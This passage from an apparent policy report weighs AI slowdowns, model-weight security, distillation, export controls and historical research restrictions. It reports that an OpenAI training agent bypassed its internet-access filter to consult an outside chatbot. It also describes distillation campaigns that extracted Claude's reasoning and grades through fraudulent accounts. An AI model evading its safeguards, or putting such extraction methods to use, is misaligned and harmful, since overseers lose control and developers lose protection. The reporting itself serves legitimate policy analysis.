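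This last defect is serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. He thinks the measure captures at most half of what matters, but still considers it highly useful and wants other companies to publish their scores.

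Companies' test losses are hard to compare even on the same text, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 800 longer tokens, its model's loss per token is 1.00, and the model looks much weaker. A company approaching a limit could exploit this by switching to longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not the effect of training on different data.

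OpenAI's own trend may have the same flaw, since GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using little test data. Because that data is OpenAI's private code, outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks scores from different laboratories cannot be compared directly. Perplexity seems useful for tracking one company's progress, particularly if embedded evaluators check the figures. An industry-wide limit would need a common test, along with tests of what models can do after all their training.

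### What the companies have paused

No shared threshold or legal waiting period existed in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the measures the company took after the July attack. In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for deployment. By its account, the pause did not cover pretraining or reinforcement learning for other purposes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

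The pause in September was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed the filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Work on less capable models was exempt, and running the top models without tools apparently was too.

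OpenAI set no end date for the September pause, but said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is how an if-then commitment should work, except that OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were sufficient. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had used the pause for safety and security work, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

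Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to say how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were, but their number suggests that the systems needed the work.

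Anthropic could still use its existing models for research during the delay. It had separately postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. If a generation takes 120 days, a six-week delay takes up as much time as three of Anthropic's 14-day waits, even if no work happens during those waits. But the delay happens only once, and Anthropic has not promised to repeat it for the following model.

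## Whether restricted capabilities can be kept from spreading

Withholding a model helps only until someone else has a similar one. An outsider can steal the weights, train another model on the first model's answers (distillation), learn the methods behind it from staff or papers, or develop the same capability independently. Nobody has measured how long each route takes on its own, and an outsider can combine them, so the times below are rough estimates.

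| Route | What the rival still needs | Time to a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Chips to run the model | Hours or days after a successful break-in |
| Distillation | A fairly good model of its own, and chips to train it further | Weeks to months |
| Leaked methods | Data, chips and a new training run | Months |
| Independent development | All of these, plus the research | Four months to more than a year |

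Theft is the fastest way for a restricted capability to spread because the weights are already trained. Breaking in takes longer than copying them. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes in under five hours. The thief then needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

The time needed for independent development varies widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed its first one, though DeepSeek's model did not fully catch up. Neither case was fully independent, since both companies could read published research and study the earlier models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would trail by 13 or 14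 months if they couldn't follow American work, which is probably a better guide to development without copying.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of protection against theft, each of which adds to the measures in the level below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

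| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security hygiene for accounts and devices |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Multifactor login, and all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
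| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection |

Because some defences are expected to fail, SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL2 does not cover threats from employees, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

The speed limit at SL4 relies on the weights being large. If data could leave at only 100 kilobytes per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days to leak out, giving security staff time to notice. The same limit would let through dozens of pages of text every second, but a company that answers millions of customers at once needs to send far more, which may be why RAND's experts disagreed about speed limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and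 very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about whether a company must restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

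### Where developers stand, and what SL5 would cost

AI companies do not publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, but their plans give some indication. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for a similar danger. IFP's essay is undated, and both companies may have changed their plans since.

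Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues during its training delay, which suggests that even a company that emphasises security had a lot left to do. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. He offers no evidence of this, but nothing the companies have published rules it out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law requiring strong security for weights, regular simulated break-ins, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers.

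The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the leading companies. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft would keep the weights in "enclaves", isolated sets of machines that each occupy a single building and run only code that has passed testing. Anything too large for an enclave's slow outgoing connection would have to leave on encrypted drives carried by hand.

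IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security programme, but $50 billion would be only about a tenth of the value of the computing contracts that Anthropic alone signed in eleven months. A company that paid this alone would still be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. IFP adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, so they have too little reason to spend the money.

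The disruption to research may be a bigger obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues say that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. They speculate that each site could instead train separately and exchange its results once a day on physical drives. Staff would also need extensive vetting and could not enter the most sensitive areas alone. Nobody seems to have estimated how much these measures would slow research. The slowdown would probably be smallest at the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, one that uses its models mainly for internal AI research and so has less need of the internet or customers.

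The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the protection could arrive after the models for which it matters most. Some of the delay is unavoidable because secure chips take years to design. Current Nvidia chips depend partly on the computer around them to keep weights secret, and their makers do not claim to protect against someone with physical access.

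### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around these defences because the distiller needs only a model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the distillers' requests among those of other customers.

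Some requests had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which another model could learn to imitate. Others had Claude grade answers, so that its grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Collecting data from a new model can therefore begin almost at once, and most of the delay in copying it comes from training on the data.

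Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, technical records and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check its conclusions. How much the Chinese companies gained is also unclear. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation can greatly improve some abilities, but the benefits are uneven, and most distillation is a fairly benign way of refining existing data.

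In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says the defences mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. A classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic bans repeat offenders, caps their use, or charges them for blocked requests. Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

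This is a large reduction if accurate, though Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. The same cut to the 16 million exchanges would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The lower number is about what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, so even a 99% cut might leave enough for a distiller that chose its questions well.

A distiller can also turn to a less protected model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil from the copy. Managed access gives some protection against copying as well as misuse, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use.

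### Methods that leave with people

Methods are much harder to guard than weights because researchers have to know them to do their work. Limiting outgoing data offers little protection when a method can be described in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels to methods and identified 44 ways methods could leak. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers could often exploit people and careless procedures. An employee might reveal a method in a conference talk or a casual conversation, or leave it visible on a screen.

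The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, dividing a project so that few people know all of it. The first two levels need little more than good ordinary practice. The highest two might require shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and contacts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to interfere with daily work more than weight security does. It could also interfere with safety research, which depends on outsiders learning how companies train their models.

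Like the MIRI group, they estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed about threefold a year, or halve it about every eight months. Someone who obtained a year's worth of a leading company's private methods would get that gain at once but would still need to train a model, so a leaked method spreads a capability more slowly than stolen weights do. But a company can't replace a leaked method as it would a stolen password, and the method may improve every model a rival trains afterwards.

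### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long a capability stays out of general circulation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

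In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The Decoder reports that these models are also much cheaper to run.

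Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to the news site Signal and Syntax, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across several subjects. The difference may come from the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to public tests, which would make the lag on those tests look shorter than it is.

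AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking steadily, but Epoch's October result falls within the range AISI found for 2025, so it is too early to conclude this. In all the measurements, the lag is months rather than years.

This lag is a rough measure of Toner's adaptation buffer, the head start that defenders get when a developer keeps its weights private. The head start could be longer if the developer discovers a dangerous capability and tells defenders before release, or much shorter if someone steals the weights.

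### Whether the head start is long enough

A head start of four to seven months is long enough to repair a typical software flaw, since maintainers usually get 90 days, but it is too short to repair all the flaws that a capable model can find. About seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic's public record listed 217 repairs, or about 31 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost three years to repair the 1,094 serious flaws that reviewers had confirmed by May. Even if the record missed half the repairs, they would need about a year and a half. People who run the software must also install each repair before it protects them.

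The backlog of unrepaired flaws matters because defenders' head start doesn't add up from one model to the next. Each new model may find more flaws, and a similar open-weight model follows a few months later. Defenders can keep up only if they repair flaws about as fast as new models find them. AISI warned that the shorter lag before open-weight models catch up leaves defenders less time to prepare.

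The flaw in DNA screening took ten months to repair, longer than the present lag. Microsoft's team got its head start by keeping the discovery quiet rather than by keeping a model private, because the design software was already open source.

Developing and approving medicines is much slower. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators in the United States and Europe, so the present lag would cover at most about 8% of that time. Emergencies can speed this up, but even the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. Until something like that works, defences against biological attack have to be ready before a dangerous model exists. The lag is better suited to distributing protective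 equipment and medicines that governments have already stockpiled.

### Whether American restraint hands China the lead

Trump says that slowing down would let China catch up, but how soon depends on how much the United States slows. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present pace. If the American companies stopped completely, their lead would last six months. If they continued at 80% of their former pace, they would lose a fifth of a month's progress every month, and the lead would last two and a half years. At 92%, it would last more than six years.

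These two speeds match the earlier estimates for a 60-day waiting period between models, depending on how much each new model speeds up research. China would therefore not take the lead quickly under a modest rule, but probably would under a long unilateral halt. The danger would be smaller than calculated if Chinese companies slowed down when they had less to copy, as ChinaTalk expects, and larger if AI soon made research much faster, because a short delay could then mean losing far more progress.

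Open-weight releases also make it harder to keep capabilities from spreading. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. An American ban would not remove Chinese models that people had already downloaded. In a statement on open weights, Anthropic called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said it had never wanted a ban. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Amodei wants export controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

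### What chip export controls add

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China so that Chinese companies can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them. The effect on their lag depends on how quickly better methods make up for missing chips. If the computing power needed for a given model halves every eight months, a company with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power can repeat the leader's latest training run after about

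8 × log₂ *k* months

A company with half the leader's computing power would wait eight months, and one with a tenth would wait about 27. This assumes that the company learns of better methods as soon as they exist and spends the same share of its computing power on training.

By this formula, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to about 55 to 70% of the leader's computing power. If Chinese companies have much less than that, they must be making up the difference in other ways, such as distillation, better methods of their own, or putting more of their chips into a single model. The measured lag therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed, because without them it might be shorter.

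Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls more important, since collecting millions of answers and training on them also takes advanced chips. This is reasonable, but distillation needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model from scratch, so the controls probably restrict it less. Export controls also do little to stop a thief from running a few copies of a stolen model.

Controls work only if governments enforce them. Wiblin thinks majorities of both parties in the new US Congress probably favor restoring and strengthening the controls and acting against smugglers. He adds that these steps would strengthen the American position in any later treaty negotiation. The US may also act against distillation. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues for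 government action because copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain each other through threats. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly disrupt training through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position and that voluntary pauses by companies can't change it.

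To make the threat less likely to start a war, states would agree in advance on what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The rest of the strategy consists of the nonproliferation measures that Toner criticises and steps to make each country more competitive. For example, countries would make advanced chips at home, because so many now come from Taiwan.

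If MAIM worked, American restraint would be less risky, because China could not safely race ahead. But MAIM depends on states recognising a dangerous project in time and agreeing on what counts as one. Unlike a nuclear test, which is unmistakable, a training run that produces a superintelligence may look like any other until late. A state might strike too early or wait too long.

MAIM is also difficult to combine with SL5. A sealed network that keeps out thieves would also keep out saboteurs, and secrecy about training would make it harder for rivals to judge whether they were in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues want both strong protection for weights and more openness about data centres. This may be possible if inspectors can see how much computing power a site uses without seeing the model.

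### China's objections and the September dialogue

In September, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. According to TechRadar, Beijing also said in its complaint of fearmongering that the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. The objection has some force, because a proposal that combines a joint slowdown with tighter chip controls could look to China like a way to preserve the American lead.

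The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement set no limits on training or release. Still, the channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and each government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

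### Controls that help without rivals

Defences such as software patches and DNA screening remain useful when rivals refuse to cooperate, because their effectiveness doesn't depend on which country's model an attacker uses.

Protecting model weights from theft helps a developer even if its rivals don't protect theirs, and the developer needs that protection more if those rivals are racing. The same applies to isolating AI agents, monitoring them and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. An agent that escapes from an American company's test does the same damage whether or not Chinese companies are careful. These measures slow development somewhat, but a company that skipped them to stay ahead could lose its lead through a single theft.

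Managed access and confidential disclosure help until a rival releases something similar, currently about four to seven months. Filtering hazardous data out of one company's models has a similar limit, because an attacker can choose the least protected model available. Once an unfiltered open-weight model has the same knowledge, the filter does little beyond making that company's own models harder to misuse.

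Export controls require the cooperation of the few other countries that make chips and chip-making machines, but not China's consent. Defences against distillation depend on other American companies adopting them too, since a distiller can switch to whichever model is easiest to copy.

The United States could reasonably adopt a short waiting period between models on its own, because this would give evaluators time to work and reduce the country's lead only slightly. But if it adopted a long slowdown, a limit on capability or a freeze and China did not, the most dangerous capabilities would still arrive, perhaps a few months later and from developers whom American evaluators could not inspect.

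## Whether restricting research prevents more harm than it causes

Even a restriction that nobody evades can do harm, because it keeps knowledge from defenders as well as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. Publishing a discovery helps attackers only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it, while it helps defenders only if they also lacked it, a remedy exists, and the remedy can reach the people who need it.

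Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a simple inequality expresses the argument. Suppose each attacker makes one attack and every attack does the same damage. Let

- *K* be the number of attackers who would have the knowledge anyway,
- *N* be the number who would get it only from the publication and could use it, and
- *r* be the share of all attacks that defenders could stop because of the publication.

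Publication then reduces the harm if

(*K* + *N*)(1 − *r*) < *K*

which is the same as

*r* > *N* / (*K* + *N*)

The right-hand side is the share of attackers that the publication created, so the remedy has to stop a larger share of attacks than that. *r* is the chance that defenders didn't already know, multiplied by how well the remedy works and by the share of targets it reaches. If any of these is zero, publication has no defensive benefit.

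### A software flaw and a pathogen

Two invented cases show how the answer can change.

| | Software flaw | Pathogen method |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who would know anyway (*K*) | 30 | 2 |
| Attackers added by publication (*N*) | 35 | 8 |
| Share of attacks the remedy must stop | More than 54% | More than 80% |
| Share it does stop (*r*) | 90% | 20% |
| Successful attacks without publication | 30 | 2 |
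| Successful attacks with publication | 6.5 | 8 |

The software's maker did not know about the flaw until publication, its patch works perfectly, and 90% of users install it. Publication therefore prevents most of the attacks, even though it more than doubles the number of people who could try one.

The pathogen method makes a virus more dangerous. Few groups could discover it or follow a published version, but the best vaccine stops only 40% of the harm and reaches only half the population. Publication makes successful attacks four times as common, and each could kill a great many people. With the same attackers but a vaccine that stopped 90% of attacks, publication would instead cut successful attacks from two to one, so the effect of publishing depends here on the vaccine.

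Publishing the software flaw before a patch existed would make *r* zero and raise attacks from 30 to 65 until users could protect themselves. The Microsoft team avoided this problem by helping to repair DNA screening software before publishing. In the invented case, telling only the software's maker would leave three successful attacks, provided the maker repaired the flaw without public pressure.

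Publishing research most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who is in it depends partly on what researchers publish. An idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model.

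Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result, which would move attackers from *N* to *K*. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this possibility and ask which decision the whole field should make, because otherwise every group could excuse its own publication by saying that another would publish anyway. The shifting baseline in Kapoor and colleagues' method creates a similar problem.

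### Attacks that nobody can patch

Software flaws are unusually easy to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing flaws was normal in his field, computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the master key than the software flaw, because they exploit how people deal with one another. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Recognising people by voice is too useful for society to give up. Software that detected artificial voices might help, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

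Detectors can also help attackers. Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to study fake news, could detect its own articles. But when the team used Grover to filter those articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect. An attacker with the detector could do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security. They support this with reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and many of the examples concern text generators from 2019. AI that finds software flaws is a partial exception because people can patch the flaws. However, repairs under Project Glasswing have been slow, which shows that a fix may exist without being widely applied.

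The analysis also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as new medicines, so research that fails the inequality may still be worth publishing. Past cases, including several in biology, can help show how often this happens.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to its hazard. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in 1976.

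Nobody knows of an epidemic caused by recombinant DNA. This doesn't prove that the pause prevented one, because the danger turned out to be smaller than many scientists had feared, and the NIH later relaxed its rules. But the pause did little harm, since it delayed only a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and scientists used the time to design safeguards. The NIH guidelines have lasted half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes some paperwork for low-risk research.

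Soviet scientists did recombinant DNA experiments during the pause, and the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The American scientists were mainly trying to prevent accidents in their own laboratories, so their precautions were useful whatever the Soviet Union did. But the pause would have been a poor defence against a hostile government.

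At the time of the Asilomar conference, most of the people who might have caused harm were careless users rather than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper suggests that the reasoning behind their inequality also applies to accidents, except that researchers can often remove the danger by changing the technology itself. Asilomar encouraged scientists to do this by using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory.

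### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities are called gain-of-function research. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details out of the two papers. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publication, and both papers appeared in full that year.

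Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, with a special review for the riskiest proposals.

Supporters of the experiments said the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared a laboratory accident or an attack. The pauses gave time for debate but did not show who was right, because both sides were arguing about very unlikely events.

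Suppose a funding pause costs $500 million a year in lost research, and the pandemic it might prevent would do $10 trillion of damage. The pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that pandemic by more than 1 in 20,000. But if the research would have produced vaccines that lowered the expected damage by the same amount, the pause would bring no net reduction in expected damage. No one can estimate the effect of the pause or the vaccines precisely enough to tell whether the pause would be worthwhile, and counting delayed papers would not help much.

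### US rules since May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for stricter rules. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the resulting policy replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and several earlier ones. The new policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas the older rules mostly applied to listed pathogens.

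The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
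5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that has died out

The ban includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and writes that it also prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In borderline cases, an independent board reviews the proposal and aims to answer within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their work might fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

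This penalty gives scientists a strong reason to avoid research near the boundary. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the policy's vague wording could make it either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Other specialists told Infection Control Today (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026) that the restrictions could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

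The pause also continued after the policy was written. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice published on 28 July, flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. The notice gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance, but the policy itself gives them 180. Some harmless projects may therefore have waited well over a year for officials to decide whether they were dangerous.

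The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries, organisations or people. It applies once someone proposes to make such an agent. The U.S. government also acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. A company without federal funding could therefore use AI to design a dangerous virus without breaking the policy, and the policy could not stop it from trying to build one.

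### Export controls on cryptography

In 1954 the US government classified cryptography, the science of secret communication, as a munition, which made exporting it without permission a federal crime. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from foreign governments, but civilian researchers gradually discovered the methods for themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The RSA algorithm, published in 1978, made the idea much more useful.

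By the early 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption, but American companies had to sell weakened versions of their software abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, on the internet. Activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have provided strong encryption but let the police read messages with a court order. Civil liberties groups, scientists and technology companies objected, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

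Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on an encryption program he had written, along with its source code. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government removed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, before those judges ruled.

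That year, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and the government can restrict even protected speech if it has a strong enough reason. A law against publishing AI methods would probably face a serious challenge, but the Bernstein case does not guarantee that a court would strike it down.

The controls lasted 46 years. They may have delayed some foreign governments, but by the 1990s *K* was large, since anyone with a computer could get strong encryption somewhere. The controls also weakened defenders, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it. Some of that damage outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened encryption once required for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

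### What security rules cost anthrax and Ebola research

After someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, Congress passed two laws restricting research on "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. The laws limited who could work with these agents and required detailed records and guarded laboratories. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules might hinder work on treatments and vaccines and so leave society more vulnerable.

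Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for these effects in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, but stayed the same for the control.

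The *Klebsiella* comparison makes it unlikely that a general change in scientific publishing caused the fall in papers per dollar. But the government greatly increased biodefence funding when it introduced the rules. New laboratories take years to build and staff, so extra money can reduce papers per dollar even without new paperwork. The comparison would not correct for this unless funding for *Klebsiella* research had grown in the same way. Papers are also an imperfect measure of useful research.

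Interviews suggest that the rules caused at least part of the increase. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant) reports that scientists told Casman that paperwork could double the time a project took, and that they were spending research money on guards, walls and security cameras. They had to record precise volumes even when moving small samples between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that getting clearance for the most secure laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training. Her group had waited nine months for a sample of a virus that killed an American soldier. Some of these delays came from separate Army rules or from other countries' laws.

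Some of the harms people had predicted did not occur. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that American scientists did not leave the field in large numbers and that the field did not come under the control of a few institutions. The number of papers rose because funding did. More organisations took part, although authors joined and left the field more often than before. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not use live, dangerous bacteria. This decline suggests that the rules discouraged some work that posed little security risk.

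The study measures the harm the rules caused but does not show whether they prevented an attack. The danger was real, since the FBI eventually concluded that an Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters. Casman recommended removing the least useful paperwork rather than the security rules as a whole.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

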